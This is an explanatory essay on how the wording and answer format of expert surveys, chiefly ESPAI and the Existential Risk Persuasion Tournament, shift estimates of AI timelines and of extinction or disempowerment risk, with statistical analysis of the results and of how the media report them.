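Respondents might take the years in the question as a hint about what period the survey team considers plausible. If the question lists 10, 20 and 50 years, someone who would otherwise have said "about five years" may become less sure and leave some probability for the later dates.

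People may also spread their probability over whatever options they see. Three listed years divide the future into four periods, the last being everything after the final year. A person with no firm view might give each period 25%, which makes the cumulative probabilities 25%, 50% and 75% by the three years.

Both ideas can explain the answers about milestones that researchers expect soon. In 2016, the people who gave years put a 90% chance on laundry-folding machines within 10 years, while those who gave probabilities put it at 55%. A pull towards an even spread would produce this kind of lower figure.

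These explanations fail for distant milestones. A hint that the event might happen within 50 years should make people expect it sooner, and so should an even spread. In 2016 the people asked for years thought there was a 50% chance that machines could do the job of an AI researcher within 50 years. If the people asked for probabilities had spread them evenly, their answer would have been 75%, but their median was 10%. The fixed-years format also produced later dates for FAOL, though the difference was smaller.

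The HLMI answers also fit poorly with the even-spread idea. Drawing straight lines between the 2023 dates from people asked for years gives about 23% within 10 years, 50% within 20 and 77% within 40. That is already almost an even spread, so a habit of spreading probability evenly should have led people asked for probabilities to give nearly the same answers, but they gave 10%, 30% and 50%.

### Doubts about whether it will happen at all

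People can also express doubt more easily in the fixed-years format. "How many years until you expect a 90% probability" seems to imply that the probability will reach 90% one day. A researcher who sees a 40% chance that machines will never do every job has no correct number to write. She can type "never", leave the question blank or invent a large number. In the fixed-years format, she can enter low percentages.

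Few people typed "never". Grace and colleagues recorded such answers as 100 million years, according to their preprint. About 390 people gave years for FAOL, so each "never" would raise the mean by roughly 260,000 years. Adamczewski reports a mean of 784,000 years for a 50% chance of FAOL, which suggests that only about three people gave this answer. Either almost everyone thinks that full automation will probably become possible eventually, or some sceptics gave a date they didn't believe in. If sceptics did that, the fixed-probabilities format produces dates that are too early, and the problem should be worst for the most demanding milestones. This explanation fits the direction of the difference for both HLMI and FAOL, unlike the ideas about hints and even spreads.

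### Misreadings and unsettled opinions

Some respondents may misunderstand the fixed-years question. They are meant to give the chance that HLMI exists by each date, so their answers shouldn't fall over time. In 2023, 196 participants gave falling probabilities for at least one question, and the team removed those answers as errors. A person who answers 50%, 30% and 20% has probably divided 100% among three periods. If she had divided it as 10%, 30% and 60%, the team would have kept her answers because they rise, and her forecast for HLMI would have seemed later than she intended.

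Confusion about whether the periods overlap can't be common enough to explain the effect. The median answers for the retail salesperson in 2016 were 30%, 60% and 91.5%. These add up to far more than 100%, so most people must have understood that the periods overlap.

Many respondents may also have no settled curve before they see the question. For example, a researcher might accept any figure between 30% and 50% for HLMI within 20 years. If she is asked for the year in which the chance reaches 50%, she may pick 20 years from now, because that is the first date at which 50% seems defensible to her. If she is asked for the chance within 20 years, she may prefer the cautious end of her range and say 30%. She would be answering honestly both times, and her two answers would match the actual medians.

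Adamczewski similarly writes in a note that, because the answers depend so much on the format, purists might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" instead of saying that experts disagree. He still thinks the answers are worth combining.

### What researchers have tested

The random assignment in ESPAI shows that the format affects AI researchers' answers, but not why. The team has kept the listed years the same from round to round, so the survey doesn't test whether those years act as hints. The HLMI question lists 40 years instead of 50, but the team didn't randomly assign half the sample to see 50. Zhang's survey used 50 years for new respondents and 40 for people recontacted from 2016, but the two groups also got different definitions of HLMI, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the listed years.

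Most of the work on narrow ranges tested people who weren't AI researchers on questions with known answers, but the findings may well apply to AI researchers' forecasts. Before the 2016 round, AI Impacts tried its questions on workers from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay, and most items showed the same format effect. The cause is therefore probably not specific to people who build AI systems.

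Some of the missing experiments would be easy to run. The team could give part of the fixed-years group 5, 10 and 20 years and another part 20, 50 and 100, then compare the answers for 20 years. If the years act as hints, people shown the later years should give 20 years a lower chance. To test whether the fixed-probabilities question hides doubt that the event will ever happen, the team could add a "never" box to half of those questionnaires and see whether more than a handful of people tick it.

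### Choosing a format

The best evidence on accuracy comes from outside AI. In *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* (2008), Ali Abbas, David Budescu and colleagues had people describe their uncertainty about the same quantities in two ways, by giving probabilities for fixed values and by giving values for fixed probabilities. When people gave probabilities, their answers were more accurate and contradicted each other less often, and most participants preferred this method. That favours fixed-years questions, but the advantage was small, and participants made a series of comparisons to arrive at each figure, whereas ESPAI respondents type three numbers into boxes. The experiment also provides little evidence about events that may be a century away.

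Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, and they count the effect as evidence that neither deserves much confidence. Respondents to the 2016 survey gave their forecasts in May and June, so their 10-year forecasts for the 32 narrow tasks fell due in mid-2026. Someone could now check which format gave higher probabilities to the tasks that machines have mastered and lower ones to the rest. The result could mislead, though, because all the tasks share one decade. If AI progressed faster than researchers expected, the format with the earlier dates will look better, even if it would have done worse in a decade of slower progress.

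Fixed-probabilities questions work for any milestone, because respondents supply the years themselves. Fixed-years questions work well only if the writer guesses the right years. For FAOL in 2023, the median answers were 0%, 2% and 10%, so estimating when those respondents would reach 50% requires extending a curve far beyond their answers. Easy milestones have the opposite problem. In 2016, the median chances that machines would beat the best human players at new levels of Angry Birds were 90%, 95% and 99.5%, so we learn little about when respondents expected it to happen.

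Fixed-probabilities questions also match older surveys such as Müller and Bostrom's, so anyone comparing that survey's dates with ESPAI's should use the ESPAI answers from that format, not the combined figure. Fixed-years questions, by contrast, let people express complete disbelief by entering 0%, and each answer is a forecast about a specific date that anyone can later score. They also suit decisions with a fixed time horizon. A government deciding whether to build something with a 20-year life needs the chance of HLMI within 20 years, and asking for that number directly is safer than working it out from dates.

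Neither format is much better than the other, so there is a good case for using both and assigning them at random. The survey team could then measure the effect of format in every round, and the main result wouldn't depend on one arbitrary choice. The team could also have a small group answer in both formats, some pages apart, and then show them where their answers conflict. Their revisions would reveal which format they trust more.

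A 50-50 average of the two dates is still too early if the answers to fixed-years questions are right, and too late if the answers to fixed-probabilities questions are. A survey report should therefore print both dates next to the combined one, e.g. "2047 (2040 when we asked for years, 2057 when we asked for probabilities)".

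## Naming the bad outcome: extinction, disempowerment or "extremely bad"

ESPAI respondents also estimate the chance of a disaster from AI, in two questions that describe the disaster differently. One combines human extinction with a similarly grave loss of human power, while the other offers a category called "extremely bad". The answers vary with the description, and in one case the direction of the difference is logically inconsistent.

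### The four wordings

The three versions of the question about extinction or disempowerment differ by only a few words. The general version begins "What probability do you put on future AI advances", and the control version replaces "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The 100-year version adds "within the next 100 years" to the general one. Grace and colleagues wrote all three to learn which scenarios researchers expect and how much difference the wording makes.

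The other question asks how high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would affect humanity in the long run. The worst of its five answer categories is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Mantic (2024), a prediction-market page that reproduces the question, lists the middle three as "on balance good", "more or less neutral" and "on balance bad".

The table gives the median answer first and the mean second. The 2024 figures come from Portfolio, which reports only the general version separately.

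| Question | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General version | 5%, 15.7% | 5%, 16.2% | 10%, 18.3% |
| Control version | 10%, 20.5% | 10%, 19.4% | – |
| 100-year version | Not asked | 5%, 14.4% | – |
| "Extremely bad" category | 5%, 14% | 5%, 9% | – |

In 2023 the median for the control version was twice as high as for the others, which exaggerates the effect of the wording. Most people answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median will probably be 5% if slightly under half of them give 10% or more, and 10% if slightly over half do. The share of respondents who gave at least 10% ranged from 41.2% to 51.4% across the versions, so the versions differed by about ten percentage points at most. The top figure must belong to the control version, since no other median reached 10%.

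Between 2023 and 2024, the median for the general version doubled from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. If half of the 2024 respondents got the general version, as in 2023, and their answers were about as spread out, chance alone would produce a change in the mean that large about one time in twenty. Researchers probably became somewhat more worried, but the typical researcher didn't become twice as worried.

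Portfolio also reports that the mean of the 1,489 answers to all three versions in 2024 was 18.2%. Of the respondents, 51% gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, adds that the lowest quarter of answers in that round were 1% or lower, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything. This slightly overstates the disagreement, because three-quarters of the respondents put the chance at 1% or more.

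### A part that exceeds the whole

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction. Terrorists could use AI to design a virus, or governments could fight a nuclear war over who builds the most powerful systems, even if the AI always did what its owners wanted. The probability of extinction by any route must therefore be at least as high as the probability of extinction through loss of control. Since the survey software assigned the questions at random, the group asked about AI advances in general should have given higher answers than the group asked about loss of control, but it gave lower ones in both 2022 and 2023.

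Answers elsewhere in the survey make this stranger. According to Portfolio, about 70% of respondents in 2024 thought that dangerous groups getting powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, deserved substantial or extreme concern. Only 46% thought so about a powerful AI with badly set goals. People who worry this much about misuse should put the total risk well above the risk from loss of control, although concern isn't the same as probability.

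The gap in 2023 was probably not due to chance. The means differ by 3.2 percentage points. The standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the answers are, was 23 points in the general group and 26 in the control group. Dividing each by the square root of the number of answers gives the typical error in each mean:

- general version: 23 / √1,321 = 0.63 points
- control version: 26 / √661 = 1.01 points

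The typical error in the difference is √(0.63² + 1.01²) = 1.19 points. The gap is about 2.7 times that, and chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. The 2022 gap was wider, at 4.8 points, but with only 149 and 162 answers it was just 1.75 times its typical error, which is weak evidence by itself. For the two rounds together, chance alone would produce such a result about 1 time in 600.

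This calculation compares means, and a few people could be responsible for the gap because many of the answers are small and a few are huge. If 30 of the 661 people in the control group had answered 90% instead of 20%, the group's mean would have been 3.2 points higher. The calculation is still valid, because the means of groups this large vary in a regular way from sample to sample, but a test that compares the ranks of the answers would show whether the shift extends beyond a small minority.

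### Why a named cause may raise the answer

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed an explanation for this kind of result in *Support Theory* (1994). They argued that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. A description that spells out particular possibilities brings them to mind and makes the whole seem more likely, an effect they called *unpacking*. For example, when people separately estimate the chances that a death was due to heart disease, cancer or some other natural cause, their estimates add up to more than other people's estimate for "natural causes".

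In that example, each part can still be smaller than the whole. In ESPAI's more extreme result, one part came out larger than the whole, which psychologists have also seen elsewhere. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman asked separate groups how likely two disasters were. The group asked about a deadly flood caused by an earthquake in California rated it more likely than the other group rated a deadly flood anywhere in North America. Mentioning the earthquake helped people imagine how the flood could happen.

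An AI researcher who reads "future AI advances" may think of better translation software and new medicines, and has to imagine a disaster herself, whereas the control version describes one.

The general group had probably thought of losing control, though. The 2023 respondents had just seen a year of news stories about it, and they had already seen extinction given as an example on the third page of the survey. If unpacking works by reminding people of what they had overlooked, the gap should have shrunk between 2022 and 2023. It did shrink, from 4.8 to 3.2 points, but a change that small could easily be due to chance.

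Some respondents may instead have misread the sentence. They may have thought the phrase "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing human extinction" told them to assume the inability and estimate only the chance of what would follow. Suppose a researcher sees a 30% chance that people will lose control of AI, and a 40% chance that losing control would end in extinction or something as bad. The team wants her to multiply the two and answer 12%. If she assumes that people have already lost control, she'll answer 40%.

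It wouldn't take many such misreadings to produce the gap. If the misreaders answered 40% on average and everyone else given the control version averaged 16.2%, like the general group, about 13% of those given the control version would have to misread it. The true share would need to be higher, since people who understood the control version should have averaged less than 16.2%. Answers to the control version were also more spread out, with the middle half covering 29 percentage points, compared with 19 for the general version. One would expect this if a minority were answering a different question, but unpacking could have the same effect if it influenced some people much more than others.

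Respondents may also disagree about what counts as a cause. Someone who thinks technology harms people only when humans fail to manage it might say that "AI advances" won't cause extinction but "human inability to control" them might. Her answers would be consistent, and the gap between them would reflect her view of responsibility more than her view of the danger.

A misreading by a minority seems at least as plausible as unpacking, and both may have contributed. The survey team could test for unpacking by giving some respondents a general version that lists several routes, including misuse and loss of control. If unpacking is the cause, their answers should be higher than answers to the version that mentions only loss of control. To test for the misreading, the team could ask for the chance of losing control and the chance of disaster if that happens, then multiply the two. AI Impacts already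 has test respondents say aloud what the questions mean to them, which should catch a misreading this common.

The puzzle also weakens AI Impacts' argument that, because the median for disaster within 100 years was 5%, researchers must put the chance over all time at 5% or more. That would follow if people answered consistently. But the same reasoning applied to the control version implies that researchers put the total risk at 10% or more, and the 1,321 people asked about that directly in 2023 gave a median of 5%. The median for the general version therefore has to come from answers to that version, because the figures for narrower versions can't set a lower limit for it.

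The 100-year version's mean of 14.4% is slightly below the general version's 16.2%, as it should be, since the general version sets no time limit. Chance could explain the difference. Taken at face value, the two means suggest that researchers place almost nine-tenths of the risk within the next century. Some of them may have read "future AI advances" in the general version as meaning the next few decades.

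### The "extremely bad" category

Two features of the HLMI question should have made its answers higher than those to the other three versions. First, it gives extinction only as an example of an "extremely bad" outcome, so the category could include disasters that the other versions leave out. Second, respondents had to assume that HLMI will exist. A researcher might think that AI can cause extinction only once it reaches HLMI, that there is an 80% chance it ever will, and that the risk of extinction would then be 10%. She should answer 10% to the HLMI question and 8% to the general version.

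The mean for "extremely bad" was 9%, a little over half the mean for the general version. The same people answered both kinds of question, so the gap can't be due to a difference in who responded.

Unpacking the alternatives to disaster may lower the probability people give to disaster itself. People who estimate only that probability may think about little else, while those who divide 100% among five outcomes also have to consider flourishing, mild benefits and no great change, each of which takes some of the total. Researchers might also count some kinds of disempowerment as "on balance bad" rather than "extremely bad". For example, someone might expect people to live comfortably under machines that make all the important decisions, and find this regrettable but not nearly as bad as extinction.

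Grace and colleagues compare the medians instead, which were 5% for "extremely bad" and 5% or 10% for the other versions. They suggest that respondents mostly took "extremely bad" to mean extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The similar medians are weak evidence for this, though it may be true. If the answers were consistent, subtracting the probability of the narrower outcome from that of the broader one would give the probability of less severe disasters, but with the means this is 9% minus 16.2%, a negative number.

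Whether researchers seem to have become less afraid also depends on the wording. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean for "extremely bad" in the HLMI question fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave it a probability of at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%, a drop far too large to be due to chance. The means for the general and control versions hardly changed. The 2022 figure for the general version is based on only 149 answers, so a fall of about three points could have gone undetected, but probably not one of five.

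### No question about extinction alone

Three of the four wordings combine extinction with severe disempowerment, and the fourth uses it as an example. Because none covers extinction alone, the split ballot in ESPAI can't show how much the words "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" add to the answers. A researcher who answers 10% could put the chance of extinction anywhere from zero to 10%.

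Grace acknowledges this in the AI Impacts FAQ and explains that the team chose the broader wording because it was interested in any outcome that amounts to the end of humanity, even if some people survive. She suspects that literal extinction accounts for only a small part of the probability. Some respondents wrote comments about other kinds of disaster, and in her experience AI researchers tend to worry more about problems other than extinction. Both are weak evidence, because people who write comments may not be typical. She also warns that the two outcomes may bring different causes to mind. "Extinction" might suggest an engineered virus, while "disempowerment" might suggest decades of handing decisions over to machines.

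Respondents also have to decide for themselves what counts as severe disempowerment. If a small group used AI to rule everyone else forever, most people would have lost all power. One respondent might not count this future, because the rulers are human and so the *human species* still has power. Another might count it because they consider it as bad as extinction. Two researchers with the same expectations could therefore give very different answers.

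To measure what the extra words add, the survey team could divide respondents into three groups. One group would estimate the chance of extinction, another the chance that people survive but permanently lose power, and the third the chance of either. The first two outcomes can't both happen, so the means of the first two groups should add up to the mean of the third. If they added up to more, that would be a sign of unpacking. The test wouldn't work with medians, which don't add up in this way.

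The questions would need more precise definitions. The extinction question could ask for the chance that AI causes the human population to fall below 5,000 by 2100. The disempowerment question could ask for the chance that, by the same year, most people are alive but AI has permanently removed their ability to influence how they are governed. The second definition is still debatable, but a respondent can tell whether the dictatorship above counts.

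### Less severe outcomes in other surveys

The threshold of 5,000 survivors comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Ezra Karger and colleagues report it in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). Participants gave separate estimates for extinction and for a catastrophe, defined as the death within five years of more than 10% of all people alive. The tournament did not separate extinction from disempowerment.

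Specialists in AI gave a median chance of 3% that AI would cause extinction by 2100 and 12% that it would cause a catastrophe. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, gave 0.38% and 2.13%. Both groups thought a catastrophe was at least four times as likely as extinction. The outcomes themselves differ, so this isn't a wording effect. Every extinction is also a catastrophe, but most catastrophes leave billions of people alive.

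The institute has since used the lower threshold with a newer panel. In late spring 2026, it asked for the chance that AI would cause the death of at least 10% of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article. That 10% is more than 800 million people.

The MIT-led survey of 272 experts set a much lower bar for a catastrophic outcome, giving a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as examples. According to IDM, the definition also includes civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the survey as a Delphi study, in which participants give anonymous estimates, see how others reasoned and then revise their own. The experts judged that, if nobody changed course, 18 of the 24 listed risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing such an outcome between 2025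 and 2030.

The two thresholds in that definition are very unequal in severity. A million deaths would make an event one of the worst disasters of the century so far, while a single large hurricane can cause $100 billion in damage. It is also unclear which losses count. In January 2025, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable, low-cost model. An expert who counted falling share prices would have to conclude that AI had already caused a catastrophe, since that loss was several times the financial threshold.

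| Survey | Outcome | Fewest deaths that count | Deadline | Median or result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | Over 8 billion | 2100 | 3% (AI specialists) |
| Tournament, 2022 | More than 10% of people die within five years | About 800 million | 2100 | 12% (AI specialists) |
| ESPAI, general version, 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | None | None | 10% |
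| Delphi study, 2025 | For example, over a million deaths or $100 billion lost | None | 2030 | Over 10% for each of 18 risks |

Three of these rows have a result of roughly 10%, but the similar figures don't show that the surveys agree. The experts in the Delphi study were considering a far milder event over a far shorter period. Subtracting the tournament's 3% from ESPAI's 10% doesn't give the chance of disempowerment either, because the people, the years and the deadlines all differ.

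Copying another survey's outcome word for word doesn't make the results comparable either. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event, which used ESPAI's general version with the word "unimpeded" added in brackets. The mean answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. The audience had chosen to attend a discussion of AI risk, answered more than two years after the researchers, and picked from ranges instead of typing a number. The added word may also have raised the answers, if people took it to rule out futures in which governments step in.

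### Headlines that shorten the outcome

Journalists reporting these surveys often reduce the outcome to "extinction". Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes the January 2024 headlines about ESPAI as all variations on a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. One was Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*. The article's opening sentence gives a 5% chance that AI will "become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity". This sentence leaves out disempowerment and combines the figure from the general version of the question with the cause from the control version, for which the median was 10%.

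Grace and colleagues shortened the outcome before journalists did. Their preprint presents the results of the three versions under the heading "How likely is AI to cause human extinction?" The full questions appear on the same pages, but readers who look only at headings and captions will think the questions were only about extinction. TIME avoided the problem with a few more words, accurately reporting that most respondents saw at least a 5% chance of "human extinction or similarly severe outcomes".

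The same shortening happens to statements by individuals. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who sees a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". People could lose control of AI and survive, so someone can agree with Christiano without forecasting extinction. If a survey team asked researchers whether they shared the warning in the headline, some who agreed with his actual words would say no.

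Reports on the Delphi study also tend to reduce its 24 separate estimates to one headline figure. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* turned the 18 risks above 10% into a single 10% chance that AI would cause catastrophic harm. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If they always occurred together, it would be 10%. The true figure is presumably somewhere in between, but the published results don't show where.

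NDTV places this figure just after Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% chance that AI could kill everyone, possibly within a decade. It describes the Delphi estimate as less alarming and gives the thresholds of a million deaths and $100 billion. Insider.gr also has a headline about whether AI will kill us all, and answers that it probably won't, though the odds are worryingly high. As evidence, it cites the Forecasting Research Institute's question about 10% of humanity dying, which more than seven billion people could survive.

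## How the answer must be given: percentages, odds, categories or agreement

Grace and colleagues explain that most ESPAI questions ask for a probability, a future year or a choice from a scale of labelled options. Other surveys ask for odds, or ask whether respondents agree with a statement. A 5% risk is the same as a 1 in 20 risk, but in one experiment, asking for odds instead of percentages and adding a list of examples cut the typical estimate of extinction risk by a factor of more than half a million.

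### From 2% to 1 in 30 million

Karger and colleagues report the experiment in *Forecasting Existential Risks*, their account of the 2022 tournament. To compare the tournament's specialists and superforecasters with the public, they surveyed 912 college graduates recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The graduates answered in percentages, and their medians were close to those of the tournament's participants.

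The team then went back to the same people with a different version of the questions. It showed them ten events and their probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from a lightning strike in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The graduates answered by filling in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

| Median estimate | As a percentage | As "1 in X", after the examples | First divided by second |
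|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction by 2100, any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction by 2100, caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

Both estimates fell by nearly six orders of magnitude (six orders of magnitude is a factor of a million). In the second version, the typical graduate rated AI as less likely to wipe out humanity this century than a random newborn is to become president.

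The ratio between the two risks hardly changed. The graduates rated extinction from any cause 2.5 times as likely as extinction from AI in the first version and twice as likely in the second. They seem to have had a fairly stable sense of how the risks compared, but no fixed idea of how large either was.

The second version changed both the format and the examples, so we can't tell which change lowered the estimates. Participants also answered it second, and people who are asked a question again may suspect their first answer was wrong. In 80,000 Hours' podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger describes a further survey in which the team removed the least likely examples. Several participants then chose the lowest number still on the list. Karger isn't sure whether they misjudged the risk or only wanted to say it was very low,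 but either way the examples clearly affected their answers.

The "1 in X" format can be confusing because a larger number means a smaller risk. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers sometimes take 1 in 700 to be more likely than 1 in 500. Some of the graduates may have typed a huge number to express a huge danger. Most of them probably understood the format, though, since their median risk for AI was lower than their median risk for all causes, as it should be.

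Randomly assigning respondents to four groups would separate the effects of the two changes. Two groups would answer in percentages and two in odds. In each pair, one group would see examples that included rare events, such as lightning, and the other would see only common ones, such as rolling a five with a die. The percentage version would give the chance of lightning as 0.0003%. If the examples caused the drop, both groups that saw rare events would give tiny probabilities.

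### Whether a researcher's 5% means 5%

The graduates' first answers resembled those of the specialists, so an AI researcher who types 5% in ESPAI may also mean something far smaller. People mostly see percentages between 1 and 99, in election forecasts or exam results, and they see odds like 1 in a million when they read about lotteries. A researcher who thinks extinction is extremely unlikely but not impossible may therefore pick a small number that looks normal as a percentage.

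Researchers who already have a view on AI risk are probably harder to influence than the public, and they are more used to probabilities. But the effect on the graduates was so large that even a much smaller effect on researchers would matter. If changing the question divided the researchers' estimates by 600 instead of 600,000, an answer of 5% would become about 1 in 12,000.

In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace gives several reasons to doubt that this is a big problem. The first is that someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% but feels she should enter a whole number would naturally type 0 or 1, so it's hard to see why she would enter 5.

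An invented example with five people shows how far this explains the experiment. They first answer 0%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 50%. After seeing the examples, the first three change their answers to 1 in 100 million, 1 in 50 million and 1 in 30 million, while the other two stay at 1 in 10 and 1 in 2. The median falls from 2% to 1 in 30 million, but the mean falls only from 12.6% to 12%. The first two people behave as Grace expects, but the third replaces 2% with a tiny number. In the experiment itself, the median first answer to the question about extinction from any cause was 5%, so at least some graduates probably answered around 5% and later gave a minuscule number. Either their first answer overstated what they believed or the examples pushed their second one too low.

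Grace also points out that many researchers gave much higher answers. If researchers who answer 5% mean less than 1%, she asks, do those who answer 10% mean less than 2%, and what would those who answer 50% mean? It would be odd if many researchers truly believed the risk was above 10% while hardly any believed it was around 5%.

This is a good defence of the high answers, which affect the mean most. Up to 62% of the 2023 respondents gave less than 10%, depending on the question. Even if all of them had answered 5% and meant zero, the mean for the general version would only fall from 16.2% to about 13%. The median would fall from 5% to almost zero. In 2024, however, the median for the general version was 10%, so a critic now has to argue that people who answer 10% also mean a tiny probability.

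An anecdote from Karger suggests that people who want to sound unworried can still pick a number well above 5%. An interviewer on a New York Times podcast asked Lina Khan, then the head of the US Federal Trade Commission, for her probability that AI would cause human extinction. She said she had to be an optimist. When the interviewer asked whether that meant zero, she replied, in Karger's paraphrase, that it was "maybe like 15%".

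Grace's third argument is that respondents who had thought most about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave numbers similar to or slightly higher than other people's. If careful thought made people realise how small their true estimates were, these respondents should have given lower numbers. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to spend time thinking about it, which could hide a downward effect. Thinking about AI is also different from practising with small probabilities. Respondents who had given the topic little or very little thought had a median of 5%, the same as everyone else's, as we would expect if 5% were a common way of saying "unlikely, but possible".

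The tournament supports this argument more strongly, because its participants forecast many rare events over several months. The AI specialists' median forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. Even the specialists' halving is far smaller than a drop by a factor of 600,000. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) also report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did little to change either side's views. But everyone in the tournament answered in percentages, so it can't show what they would have said in odds.

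### Which answer to trust

Grace notes that even if researchers reacted like the graduates, their lower answers wouldn't necessarily be more reliable. Karger's team can test this with events whose probabilities are known. In the podcast, he asks the presenter, Luisa Rodriguez, how likely someone in the US is to die from a bee or wasp sting. She first guesses less than 1 in a million. After he tells her that the figure for lightning is about 1 in 300,000, she revises this to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of around 1 in 50,000.

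The example therefore made her answer more accurate by raising it, which shows that comparisons with rare events don't have to lower people's estimates. But this is only one guess, and deaths from stings, unlike human extinction, have a long statistical record. Karger expects such comparisons to help most people, because few people have much experience with chances like 1 in 10,000. He told 80,000 Hours that a larger experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, had found that some ways of asking produced more accurate forecasts of unlikely events, though it had data from only a few hundred people at that point.

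Nobody appears to have repeated the original experiment with AI researchers. Karger said in the interview that his team hadn't tried it on specialists or superforecasters, and Grace wrote in October 2025 that she knew of only one observation of the effect. The closest later evidence is another AI Impacts survey, of about 570 members of the public. PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, a machine-written summary, reports that people's risk estimates depended on whether they answered with a text box, a slider or buttons. This suggests format alone can affect the answers, but the summary doesn't give the size of the effect.

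### Round numbers

People who type a probability into a box tend to choose 0, 1, 5, 10 or 50, even though they could enter 7 or 0.3. Some round because they don't think their judgment is more precise than that. Others use a round number to express something other than a probability.

People who answer 50% often mean "I have no idea". Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) asked Dutch adults for the chances of health events such as catching flu, and randomly assigned them to answer in an empty box or on a visual scale from 0% to 100%. People used 0%, 50% and 100% less often on the scale, and answers on the scale predicted what happened to them at least as well as answers in the box. Some people who type 50% in a box may have no settled number in mind. Such answers have a large effect on the mean in a survey about extinction. If one respondent in ten typed 50% to express ignorance, those answers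 alone would contribute five percentage points to it.

ESPAI has a related problem with answers at both ends of the scale. Grace and colleagues asked how much slower AI progress would have been over the past decade with half as much funding, computing progress or other inputs. They received far more answers of 0% and 100% than they expected, and suspect that some respondents misunderstood the question.

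Rounding also keeps medians stable until they suddenly jump. In the FAQ, Grace imagines that the least worried 5% of respondents left the 2023 survey early and the least worried 5% of the rest skipped the final question, which was about extinction. She calculates that the median would still have been 5%. So many people had typed exactly 5% that removing some lower answers made no difference. Once the middle of the group moves past that cluster, the median jumps to the next popular answer, as it did for the general version in 2024.

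Rounding to whole percentages removes most of the information in answers below 1%. Suppose every researcher in a group thinks the chance of extinction is 1 in 10,000. If half of them type 0% and half type 1%, their mean is 0.5%, which is 50 times too high. If they all type 0%, they seem certain that extinction can't happen. Grace thinks that many of the 0% and 1% answers in ESPAI may stand for tiny fractions of a percent. As she says, this hardly affects a mean of 16%, and it doesn't affect a median of 5%. But it would matter a lot to anyone using the survey to check whether researchers put the risk below a very low limit.

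A median can also hide how common the lowest answers are. When Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked Americans about the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, the most common answer was around 1%, but the median was around 15%.

People accustomed to very small numbers do use them. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the tournament, compared a forecast near the top of the range with one near the bottom, leaving out zeros. For each of four categories of extinction risk, the higher forecast was at least 66,500 times the lower one. Between 3% and 6% of the forecasts were exactly zero. Most of these came from superforecasters, who know that zero literally means impossible but presumably meant that the risk was too small to bother with.

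A survey can make such answers easier to interpret by defining the ends of the scale. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, told respondents that 0% means an event will certainly never occur and 100% that it certainly will. A survey can also invite decimals and show each answer in another form, such as "0.1%, or 1 in 1,000", before the respondent confirms it. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* recommends presenting numbers in more than one format, and prefers frequencies, such as 3 in 10,000, for chances below 1%.

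### Words instead of numbers

With verbal categories, respondents don't have to invent a number, but people understand the words differently. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2017) gives an example from 1961, when the US Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the planned Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba had about a 30% chance of success. They told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance". The officer who wrote the report thought readers would understand this as "not too good", but Kennedy took it to mean the odds were favourable.

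The study used forecasts from a large geopolitical tournament and found that rounding numerical forecasts to a few verbal categories made them less accurate, even when the most extreme forecasts were excluded. Replacing a researcher's answer of 5% or 10% with "unlikely" can therefore discard real information, even though the choice between the two numbers may look arbitrary.

ESPAI avoids some of the ambiguity by attaching numbers to its words. One question describes an argument that AI would speed up its own development, making technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Respondents rate how likely the argument is to be broadly correct, on a scale from "quite unlikely" (0–20%) to "quite likely" (81–100%). The middle category, "about even chance", covers 41–60%. In 2016 about half the respondents chose this category or a higher one, and about 70% chose it or a lower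 one. A reporter could accurately write either that about half of researchers think the argument has at least an even chance of being correct, or that most think it has an even chance at best.

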